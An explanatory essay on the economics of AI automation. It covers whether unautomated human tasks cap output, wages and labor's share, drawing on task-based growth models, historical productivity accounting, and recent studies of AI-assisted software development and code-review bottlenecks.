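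Farming is his main example. Agriculture employed 80 to 90 percent of American workers in the 18th century and employs less than 2 percent now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher and labor still receives about two thirds of national income. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while corn chips cost about $4 a pound because of the processing, transport and retail work in between.

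This argument holds in the task model as long as the automated share of tasks stays fixed, because better machines then raise wages just as more machines do. With 99 percent of tasks automated, increasing the number of machines per worker from 99 to 10,000 raises the wage from 1 to 2,550.

But better AI usually also does more tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one way this could happen. When tasks are complements, the economy does more of the work for which AI has little training data, which is often the work people do. That work produces data, and AI eventually learns to do the work from that data. Complementarity, which keeps wages high in the simpler models, then makes them stagnate in the long run. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for bottlenecks that persist for reasons other than a lack of data, such as physical care that robots can't yet provide.

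Jones considers full automation far off, but agrees that it would give machine owners almost all income. He suggests that workers' living standards might still rise despite lower earnings, because goods would be very cheap. Amodei is more doubtful, because if AI systems were thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with a person could outweigh the benefit of hiring one.

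Average wages could also hide much of the harm to workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats human and artificial labor as substitutes. In its model, total labor income can shrink near full automation because fewer jobs need people, even as average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Korinek and Suh find a similar split when workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Wages keep rising for the shrinking group who can still do tasks that machines can't, while everyone else earns what a machine earns.

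## Must every task be automated for the limit to disappear?

The CES formula has an output ceiling because the same σ below 1 applies to every task, so a shortage of any kind of human work limits total output. In reality, the economy probably depends on some tasks much more than others. It would collapse without electricity, but it could keep growing with a fixed number of poetry readings. If the only tasks left to people are like poetry readings, output may have no ceiling even though automation is incomplete.

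### Work that growth requires

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds this distinction into a task model. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If output grows without limit, either the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it must too. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount, without becoming ever more valuable, while output keeps growing. Restrepo suggests energy, logistics, science and national security as bottleneck work, and crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and judging as supplementary work. These examples are illustrative, since the boundary depends on what people will want and how firms will produce it.

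In the model, the amount of a task done is L + Q/α, where L is labor, Q is computing power, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labor. For physical work, Q also includes the energy machines use. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that total computing power grows without limit.

Machines therefore eventually do all bottleneck work. Suppose only people did some bottleneck task while computers did more and more of everything else. One more unit of the task would become ever more valuable, but a computer could supply it with a fixed amount of computing power. Its value would eventually exceed the cost of that computing power, and firms would automate the task. The value of supplementary work may stay below the cost of automating it forever, so people may keep doing it.

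This differs from the CES formula. In one example, machines produce a growing quantity e of energy, and people provide a fixed quantity h = 1 of hospitality. With σ = 0.5 and no task weights, the CES formula gives output Y = 1/(1/e + 1/h). If energy is also useful by itself, output is instead Y = e + 1/(1/e + 1/h).

| Energy | Output, CES | Hospitality's share of income, CES | Output, alternative | Hospitality's share of income, alternative |
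|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 101 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 99.99% | 10,001 | 0.01% |

In both economies, only people provide hospitality, but it limits output only in the first. In the alternative economy, hospitality is supplementary because it never adds more than 1 to output.

In a CES formula with any finite σ, every task is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, so choosing a different finite σ can't make a task supplementary. Even at σ = 2, a task done in a fixed amount keeps becoming more valuable as output grows, though it doesn't stop that growth. A bottleneck in this sense is therefore not always a weak link, meaning a task that holds total output down.

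### Growth, wages and labor's share in Restrepo's economy

Once machines do all bottleneck work, output becomes:

Y = A(Q + H) + N

A is the output from one unit of computing power, and Q is now total computing power. H is the computing power needed to replace the people who work alongside machines. N is the contribution of everyone else, including those who do the work left to people. Since H and N are fixed, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power.

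If computers also do scientific research, output grows faster than computing power. Suppose computing power grows 20 percent a year and each 1 percent of growth in research effort sustains a third of a percent of growth in technology. Output then grows about 27 percent a year. Growth doesn't explode, because computing power grows at a fixed rate in this model. In the explosive models described earlier, higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again.

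A worker who competes with machines earns A times the computing power needed to replace them at the hardest task they do. People in supplementary work earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise firms would automate the work. Having a job that isn't automated therefore doesn't protect workers from stagnant wages, and labor's share of income falls to zero as computing power grows.

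Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computing power as a brain has, replacing eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times that total. Labor's share of income could stay above half until computing power had grown by that factor, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. At a theoretical long-run limit of 10^54 operations a second, labor's share would be close to zero.

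Restrepo also shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could produce more by leaving and running their own economy without AGI. But this compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power at all, so it doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. The result can also fail if the separate economy has to compete for land or other scarce resources.

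The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each worker's tasks gradually, from the least to the most computationally demanding, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, wages jump up or down with each breakthrough, and workers suffer a sudden loss when the last task they can do is automated.

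### What if machines can never do one essential task?

Restrepo's conclusion depends on α being finite for all bottleneck work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, asks what happens if some physical bottleneck has an infinite α. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can take machines far more computation than logic or mathematics.

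In Bara's example, output is the square root of cognitive work times physical work, and replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing power as replacing an hour of cognitive work. Computing power grows 22 percent a year. Machines finish taking over cognitive work after about 11.5 years, and labor then receives half of income. They don't start on physical work until year 92. Bara puts labor's share at zero by year 100, but Restrepo's formula gives about 17 percent for that year.

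If machines could never do the physical work, labor's share of income would stay at 50 percent. Because σ is 1 in this example, output would still have no ceiling, but it would grow only half as fast as computing power. With σ below 1, output would approach a ceiling and labor's share would approach 100 percent.

A very large computing requirement only delays full automation. With computing power growing 22 percent a year, a ten-million-fold difference in computing requirements corresponds to a delay of 81 years. If computing power doubled every year, the delay would be 23 years. Evidence that robots need enormous amounts of computation therefore supports a long delay much better than a permanent limit.

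### Is there a hardest task?

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do all tasks below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises exponentially. Automation is eventually complete only if the complexity of human tasks has an upper bound.

If there is a limit to how hard tasks can be, machines reach the hardest task at a definite date. The argument for such a limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. In the simulation where full automation takes 20 years, the human share of tasks falls in a straight line from 39 percent to zero, or about 2 percentage points a year. The share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year therefore rises from 5 percent at first to 10 percent after ten years and 20 percent after fifteen.

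If task complexity has no upper bound, there are always harder tasks left to automate. Korinek and Suh assume a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the complexity machines can handle automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. The share of tasks left to humans then shrinks at a constant rate but never reaches zero, so the limit on output rises steadily, as described earlier.

An infinite tail of harder tasks is difficult to take literally. Suppose the level of complexity machines can handle doubles every two years, as in Moore's Law, and the human share falls 1 percent a year. By the time that share had fallen from 39 to 1 percent, machines could handle tasks about 10^55 times as complex as the hardest they can do today. Human brains perform at most 10^18 operations a second, so people could hardly be doing such tasks unless machines did them extraordinarily inefficiently.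 The tail could still look infinite for decades, and it makes more sense if people refuse to hand over some of the remaining tasks.

Automation may not be complete as soon as the hardest task can be automated. In Restrepo's model, people may keep doing a task until there is enough computing power to make automating it worthwhile.

### What if machines learn from the work itself?

In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines improve at a task as data about it accumulate. Their productivity at each task is f·D^η, where D is the amount of data and f measures how useful the data are for that task. The exponent η (eta) is between 0 and 1, and a lower η means that additional data lose value faster. Both people and machines produce data about a task when they do it.

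The human share of tasks tends to zero if either of two conditions holds:

- σ is no greater than 1/η. Since 1/η is above 1, this condition holds whenever tasks are complements.
- Data spill over between all tasks, directly or through a chain of other tasks. Data from driving might help with warehouse work, for example, and data from warehouse work might help with nursing.

Complementarity helps because it shifts work toward tasks with little data, the same effect that makes wages stagnate in this model.

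In this model, automation never stalls in the case where stalling would limit output. It can stall if σ is above 1/η, data from one task don't help machines with others, and tasks differ enough in how useful their data are. Machines are then concentrated in the tasks with plentiful data and never become good at the rest. With η = 0.2, this requires σ above 5. Tasks are good substitutes at such a high σ, so the remaining human work doesn't limit output.

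It can still take an extremely long time. With a fixed stock of machines, the human share eventually falls in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.2, halving the share takes 15 times as long as the time already elapsed. Output eventually rises in inverse proportion to the human share, so doubling output takes just as long. If η is 0.5, halving the share takes only as long as the time already elapsed. In the version where all tasks are alike, if the economy also saves and builds more machines, output becomes infinite and automation becomes complete at the same finite date.

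These results assume that enough data can make machines arbitrarily productive at any task. If more data stopped improving machines before they became worth using at some essential task, people would keep doing that task and the limit on output would remain.

### Tasks that people keep by law or by choice

Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", which society reserves for people although machines could do them. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They treat these jobs as complements to all other tasks, so reserving even a small share of tasks forever puts a ceiling on output. Restrepo, by contrast, includes judging among his examples of supplementary work. If that is right, keeping human judges would create no ceiling.

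The answer seems to depend on whether the human work required by a rule grows with output. If every commercial contract needed a human judge's approval, the number of judges would limit the number of contracts. But the economy could grow a thousandfold under a law that only required nine human judges on a constitutional court, since the court wouldn't need more judges. A limit may also be too high to matter for a long time if people keep only a tiny share of tasks.

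Such rules may not last either. Korinek and Suh note that if AI judges became clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, it might be hard to defend leaving decisions to people. Robots might also become impossible to tell apart from humans in services that people prefer to get from other people.

Restrepo treats work that relies on the human touch as possible to automate, though a computer might need a great deal of computing power to make up for not being human. If a computer matched the best therapists in the world, had perfect information about the patient and was available at any hour, few people might insist on a human therapist.

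This argument is plausible for therapy and medicine, where people mainly want to get better. It is weaker when human involvement is part of the product. Philip Trammell's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) calls such goods "human-intrinsic". A concert by human musicians requires human musicians, even if robots can produce exactly the same sound. For these goods, α is infinite by definition, and full automation in the strict sense is impossible as long as anyone wants them.

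### Can a small remainder take most of the spending?

Forethought illustrates the possible effect with a simple measure of how well off people are:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here K and L are the quantities of machine-made and human-made goods, and e is about 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of utility, and human-made goods can add at most 1. People can live well without human-made goods, but they get less and less out of each additional machine-made good.

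In the next table, the quantity of human-made goods stays at L = 1, and prices are proportional to the benefit of one more unit of each good. The last column shows real consumption growth under the standard definition, which weights the growth of each good by its share of spending. It assumes that the quantity of machine-made goods grows 15 percent a year.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Human-made share of spending | Total utility | Share of utility from human-made goods | Growth of measured consumption |
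|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 6.95 | 9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 10.13 | 6% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 52% | 10.56 | 6% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 99% | 10.63 | 6% | 0.2% |

People end up spending almost all their money on human-made goods, even though these provide only 6 percent of utility. Labor's share of income can therefore approach 100 percent even if people would lose little by giving up those goods.

In this example, measured consumption can rise only about 4.2-fold from its level at K = 1, however many machine-made goods there are. Without human-made goods, it would grow 15 percent a year forever, but utility could never exceed 10. People are therefore better off in the economy with human-made goods, even though its measured consumption is capped.

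Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, makes the same point with food and string quartets. Food production grows 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows 1 percent a year. Spending shifts toward performances, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent toward 1 percent, even though people have just as much food as before and can now also hear music. We therefore can't infer from a ceiling on measured output how much better off people could become.

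Utility is bounded in Forethought's example too, but mainly because people get tired of machine-made goods, not because human work is scarce. New kinds of goods could raise that bound. Machines could also keep increasing in number while measured consumption stayed flat. Forethought points out that standard models use one formula for both consumer goods and machines, so a human task that limits one also limits the other. If machines can build machines without human help, a preference for human musicians does not limit the number of robots or power plants.

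Despite this example, Forethought concludes that labor's share will probably fall toward zero. One reason is that enjoying human-made goods takes time. If robots provide much better entertainment, some people might not spend an evening at a human concert even if the tickets were free. Machines can also invent new goods that compete with human-made ones. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of US soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today as other sodas appeared, though none was identical to it.

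Spending could also go to other scarce things, such as natural beaches, or to contests like wars and lawsuits, in which each side wants more machines than its opponent. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation now account for only 1.1 percent of GDP, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 percent. These arguments make it doubtful that human-made goods will ever dominate spending, but they don't show that demand for them will disappear.

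### Do new tasks bring the limit back?

Automation might never be complete if people keep inventing work that only they can do. But new tasks are awkward to add to a model in which tasks are complements because, as Jones and Tonetti point out, an added task could easily lower output.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks. Machines do 99 of them without limit, and everyone works on the last one. If a new task appears that only people can do, the workforce splits between two tasks. With a plain sum over tasks, output falls by half at σ = 0, by 63 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 75 percent at σ = 0.5. The losses exceed half at the higher values of σ because adding a task to the sum also lowers output in itself.

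This makes sense for a new safety inspection that the law requires, but not for a voluntary invention, since people could ignore the new task and produce as before. Repairing computers and entering data into spreadsheets were once new tasks, and people took them up because computers were worth having.

Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks, but they also explored a two-level model in which tasks combine into goods and people value a greater variety of goods. In that model, a new good can bring new tasks without holding back the old goods. They report that this version is much more complicated but leads to many of the same predictions.

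The two-level structure could nevertheless change what it takes to remove the ceiling. Suppose tasks are complements within each good, but the goods are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2. If machines can do every task for one good, they can produce unlimited amounts of it, and total output has no ceiling even if all the other goods still need people. If the goods are complements instead, the ceiling disappears only when machines can do every task for every good. Removing the ceiling therefore depends on whether machines can do all the tasks for enough goods, and on how well those goods replace the others.

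New tasks may also stay human only for a while. *Data-Driven Automation* suggests that people have an advantage at new tasks because machines have little data to learn from, but that people produce that data by doing the work. If new tasks closely resemble old ones, machines may be good at them almost from the start. People would keep a lasting share of tasks only if new ones appeared faster than machines could learn them.

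## What evidence is there that unautomated tasks limit output?

No economy has been observed near full automation, so nobody has seen output level off because people still did the last few tasks. Economists have instead looked for weaker evidence in how much past US growth depended on giving machines new tasks, and in how spending on computers changed as computing became cheap. More recently, they have been able to study software teams in which AI writes most of the code and people do much of the other work.

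### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti try to explain growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that doesn't come from additional machines and labor. In the US private business sector, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. They use federal productivity statistics for private business and agriculture since 1950, and for four industries between 1987 and 2017.

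They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + s·(m − h)

Here m is the yearly improvement of machines at the tasks they already do, h is the yearly improvement of people at theirs, and s is capital's share of income. The baseline is h plus all other progress, such as better products.

The switch from a worker to a machine doesn't appear in this equation. Firms automate a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much growth comes from new firms. New firms account for very little growth if Google counts as new only in its first year, but for nearly all of it if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

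The baseline is the growth in labor's effectiveness, 2.3 percent a year, minus the part that came from automation. Automation made labor more effective by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year and σ = 0.3, this effect is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year, so the baseline is about −0.1 percent. Given that baseline, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the TFP growth in the data.

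If machines had kept improving at this pace but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, their original tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. The actual share that year was 42 percent. Rapid improvement in machines would then have hardly affected total output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that TFP growth would have been lower by at least 1.0 percentage point a year, or 87 percent of total TFP growth when calculated from unrounded figures.

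| Sector | Automation stops in | Actual TFP growth per year | Share of TFP growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 20% |

The four industries lose less than private business mainly because their automation stops later, so the losses have less time to build up. The Markus' Academy summary attributes around half of past growth to automation, which is closer to these industry results than to the 87 percent.

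Besides competitive markets and the value of σ, the calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that tasks never go back from machines to people. The second is that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labor as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to do easily what people find hard and therefore expensive. The third is that machines and people would have improved just as fast if automation had stopped. Jones and Tonetti concede that research would probably have changed direction in that case, so the 87 percent is more an accounting result than an estimate of what would have happened.

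### How much depends on the automation rate?

The next table shows how the results for private business change with σ and with the automation rate.

| Assumption | Baseline growth (at most) | Machines' lead over people (at least) | Share of TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
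| σ = 0.3, half the automation rate | 1.1% | 0.1 points | left blank |

A loss of 134 percent means productivity would have fallen since 1950. The conclusion holds even at a much lower σ of 0.1, where freezing automation removes more than half of TFP growth.

The result doesn't hold if the automation rate is much lower. At half the rate, machines need to have improved only slightly faster than people, and baseline progress explains almost all of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell blank, but multiplying the machines' lead of 0.1 points by the full 2023 capital share of 42 percent gives 0.04 points a year, or less than 4 percent of TFP growth. In their January 2026 slides, which used σ = 0.5, halving the automation rate lowered the loss from 134 to 45 percent.

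Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The true figure for 2023 could plausibly be 64 percent, which would make the automation rate half as high.

ChatGPT's Deep Research tool produced these estimates. It could list only tasks that people could do and that existed both in 1950 and today, and it could count a task as partly automated. The published instructions for the car industry still include a direction to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task," apparently left over from the instructions for agriculture. Jones and Tonetti call the estimation exercise their "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

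Other methods give different results. Jones and Tonetti report that Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu used industry data to infer how productive machines are within tasks, and found that this productivity has grown little in manufacturing since 1960. The Jones and Liu study assumed constant labor productivity and no other sources of progress, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest quite different histories of automation.

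The accounting also assumes that tasks are complements, so it can't test whether they are. In its estimates, the effectiveness of machines in private business, B in the earlier formula, fell by 1.0 percent a year. With roughly stable income shares, this means capital input grew about one percentage point a year faster than output. Automation lowers B only when σ is below 1, so the fall is an independent hint that tasks are complements. But statisticians would also find a fall in B if they overestimated how quickly new machines improve, since that would exaggerate the growth of capital input.

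### Why did computers' share of income fall?

A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of private business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough extra computing as its price fell to raise that share. Jones gives an example of what might limit this substitution. A computer can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

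The fall in computing's share fits a σ below 1, but the size of the fall hardly narrows the range of possible values. If computing power grew 1,000-fold relative to everything else while its share fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, and computers did the same tasks throughout, the CES formula implies a σ of about 0.95. With σ = 0.3, the share would have practically disappeared.

σ can therefore be as low as 0.3 only if computers also took over many new tasks, which raised their share and offset most of the fall. They clearly took over some. In the late 1990s, computers' share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent even as computing became much cheaper. But without a separate measure of these new uses, we can't tell a σ of 0.3 with many new tasks from a σ of 0.9 with few.

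The fall could also have other causes. The data cover only information-processing equipment, so they would leave out any spending that firms moved to software, or to cars and other machines with computers inside them. The fall is also measured from 2000, the peak of the dot-com boom, and is only about half as large when measured from the earlier level of 3.7 percent. The statistics date from December 2024, so they miss the most recent spending on AI data centers. If that spending raised computers' share, it wouldn't refute complementarity, since AI is also taking over new tasks.

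### What do estimates of capital-labor substitution show?

Economists have many estimates of how easily capital and labor replace each other in the economy as a whole, and those cited here are all below 1. Among the studies Jones and Tonetti cite, Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a meta-analysis, Young finds about 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87.

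In the task model, such estimates are upper bounds on σ, because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise. Suppose σ is 0.3 and wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If firms automated no more tasks, they would raise machine input relative to labor by about 3 percent. If further automation brought the total increase to 5 percent, an economist who saw only that total would measure an elasticity of 0.5.

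The bound's usefulness depends on the true elasticity between capital and labor. If that elasticity is 0.3, σ is probably even lower than Jones and Tonetti assume. If it is 0.87, the bound rules out very little, and the output ceiling could be too high to matter.

These estimates may also be a poor guide to an economy near full automation. They come from economies in which people did a large share of the tasks. Even in computers and electronics, the most automated sector that Jones and Tonetti measure, people still do more than a tenth of them. In the CES formula, σ stays constant even as machines become thousands of times more abundant, and no data can yet confirm that it would.

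The energy and hospitality example from the previous section shows how this assumption can fail. In the version where energy is also useful by itself, output is Y = e + 1/(1/e + 1/h), and it has no ceiling. An economist who measured the elasticity of substitution between energy (e) and hospitality (h) at different times would get these results:

| Energy per unit of hospitality | Elasticity of substitution |
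|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 50 |

While energy was scarce, the two would look like complements, so the economist would predict a ceiling that doesn't exist. The economist could also miss a real ceiling, if the last tasks left to people were harder to do without than the ones machines took over earlier.

### Does more AI-written code lead to more finished software?

Software is probably the best place to look for evidence that unautomated tasks limit output, because AI writes so much of the code and developers record every stage of their work. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of US developers' Python functions but raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6 percent. The study's data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long coding tasks by themselves.

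In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They match each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active a year earlier, because developers in the same year might be using AI undetected. They compare the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption at each stage of the work, from lines of code to commits (saved sets of changes), pull requests (changes submitted for review) and finally releases.

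| Stage | Effect of autocomplete | Added effect of agents that developers supervise | Effect of all tools, including autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | about +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | about +30% |

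Developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. Part of this gap arises because AI agents tend to write longer code for the same purpose, but the percentage increase in commits was still six times the percentage increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues fit a chain of CES formulas to the autocomplete results, with each stage combining the output of the stage before it with human effort. The best fit has an elasticity of 0.25 and gives the earlier stage's output a weight of 0.75. With these values, if human effort at later stages stays fixed, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5 percent, which is about as much as autocomplete had already raised them.

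Agents then raised releases by another 20 percent, more than any improvement in writing code alone could produce in the fitted model. Demirer and colleagues explain that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI does more of this work. In terms of the task model, agents increased the share of automated tasks, which raised the ceiling on output.

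They acknowledge that the estimate of 0.25 is only suggestive. Gains would also shrink from stage to stage with σ = 1, because human effort would dilute them at each step. The estimate is low because the losses are largest between lines of code and files, and because the same weight, 0.75, is assumed at every stage. If the weights could differ between stages, σ = 1 would also reproduce most of the pattern of losses.

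Code output alone is an even weaker guide to σ. In the model from METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an eightfold rise in code makes researchers about 2.8 times as productive, almost regardless of σ. When σ is low, researchers spend less time on coding, so AI must have sped up coding by more than eightfold to produce that much code, and this larger speedup roughly cancels the stronger bottleneck.

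The results for releases are also less certain than the others. The sample is much smaller because it excludes developers who had no releases in the weeks before adoption. When Demirer and colleagues examined each product separately, the increase in releases was 29 percent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code but close to zero among users of GitHub's and OpenAI's agents.

App stores also show a gap between how much software is made and how much is used. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. People also have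 limited time to use apps, which would limit total use even if AI did every task in making them.

### Is this a ceiling or a delay?

A company that gets much more code without much more finished software may have reached a real limit, or it may not yet have reorganized its work. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers attributed the gap to unchanged human processes, which suggests the gap is temporary. But Demirer added that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to do because AI does them badly, and reorganizing would not remove those.

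The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

After ten months, pull requests per active developer at the company had risen from 21 to 44 a month, or 2.09-fold. He et al. compare the change in each developer's pull requests after adopting AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, and attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

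Human review became a bottleneck. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. If every change had needed a fixed amount of human review and reviewers had been fully occupied from the start, output could have risen only 1.5-fold.

The company got past this limit by changing how it reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
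| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. Careful human attention was about as scarce as before, and the company produced more by giving each change less of it.

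Human review limited the number of completed changes only temporarily. Part of the delay came from the time it took to adjust. Throughput barely moved when the company announced its goal, rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and grew further as developers used it more. He et al. compare this to the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms reorganized work and people learned new skills. The limit also eased because machines took over much of the reviewing. The ceiling in the task model applies to a fixed set of automated tasks, so growth after a company automates its bottleneck is consistent with an earlier ceiling.

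It is harder to tell whether the company gave up something essential. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of quick follow-up fixes did not rise, but these measures can miss security flaws and code that becomes difficult to maintain. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a study in which AI sped up projects at first but caused a lasting increase in the complexity of their code. If complexity eventually slows developers down, the company has postponed some of the human work instead of removing it.

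The company also had unusually good conditions, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by only about 12 percent in code from before 2022, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 44 percent in newer code. Pull requests also measure only part of what a software company does, not whether it chose the right features or whether customers benefited. Choosing features might become the next bottleneck.

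Evidence for the whole economy is only beginning to appear. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas first found that the gains seen in studies of individual tasks weren't visible in national statistics, but wrote in March 2026 that revised data showed signs of them. National gains would at first be smaller than task-level gains whether firms were still adjusting to AI or unautomated tasks were limiting output. Unautomated tasks would become the likelier explanation only if output still failed to catch up after firms had finished reorganizing and AI had stopped taking over new tasks.
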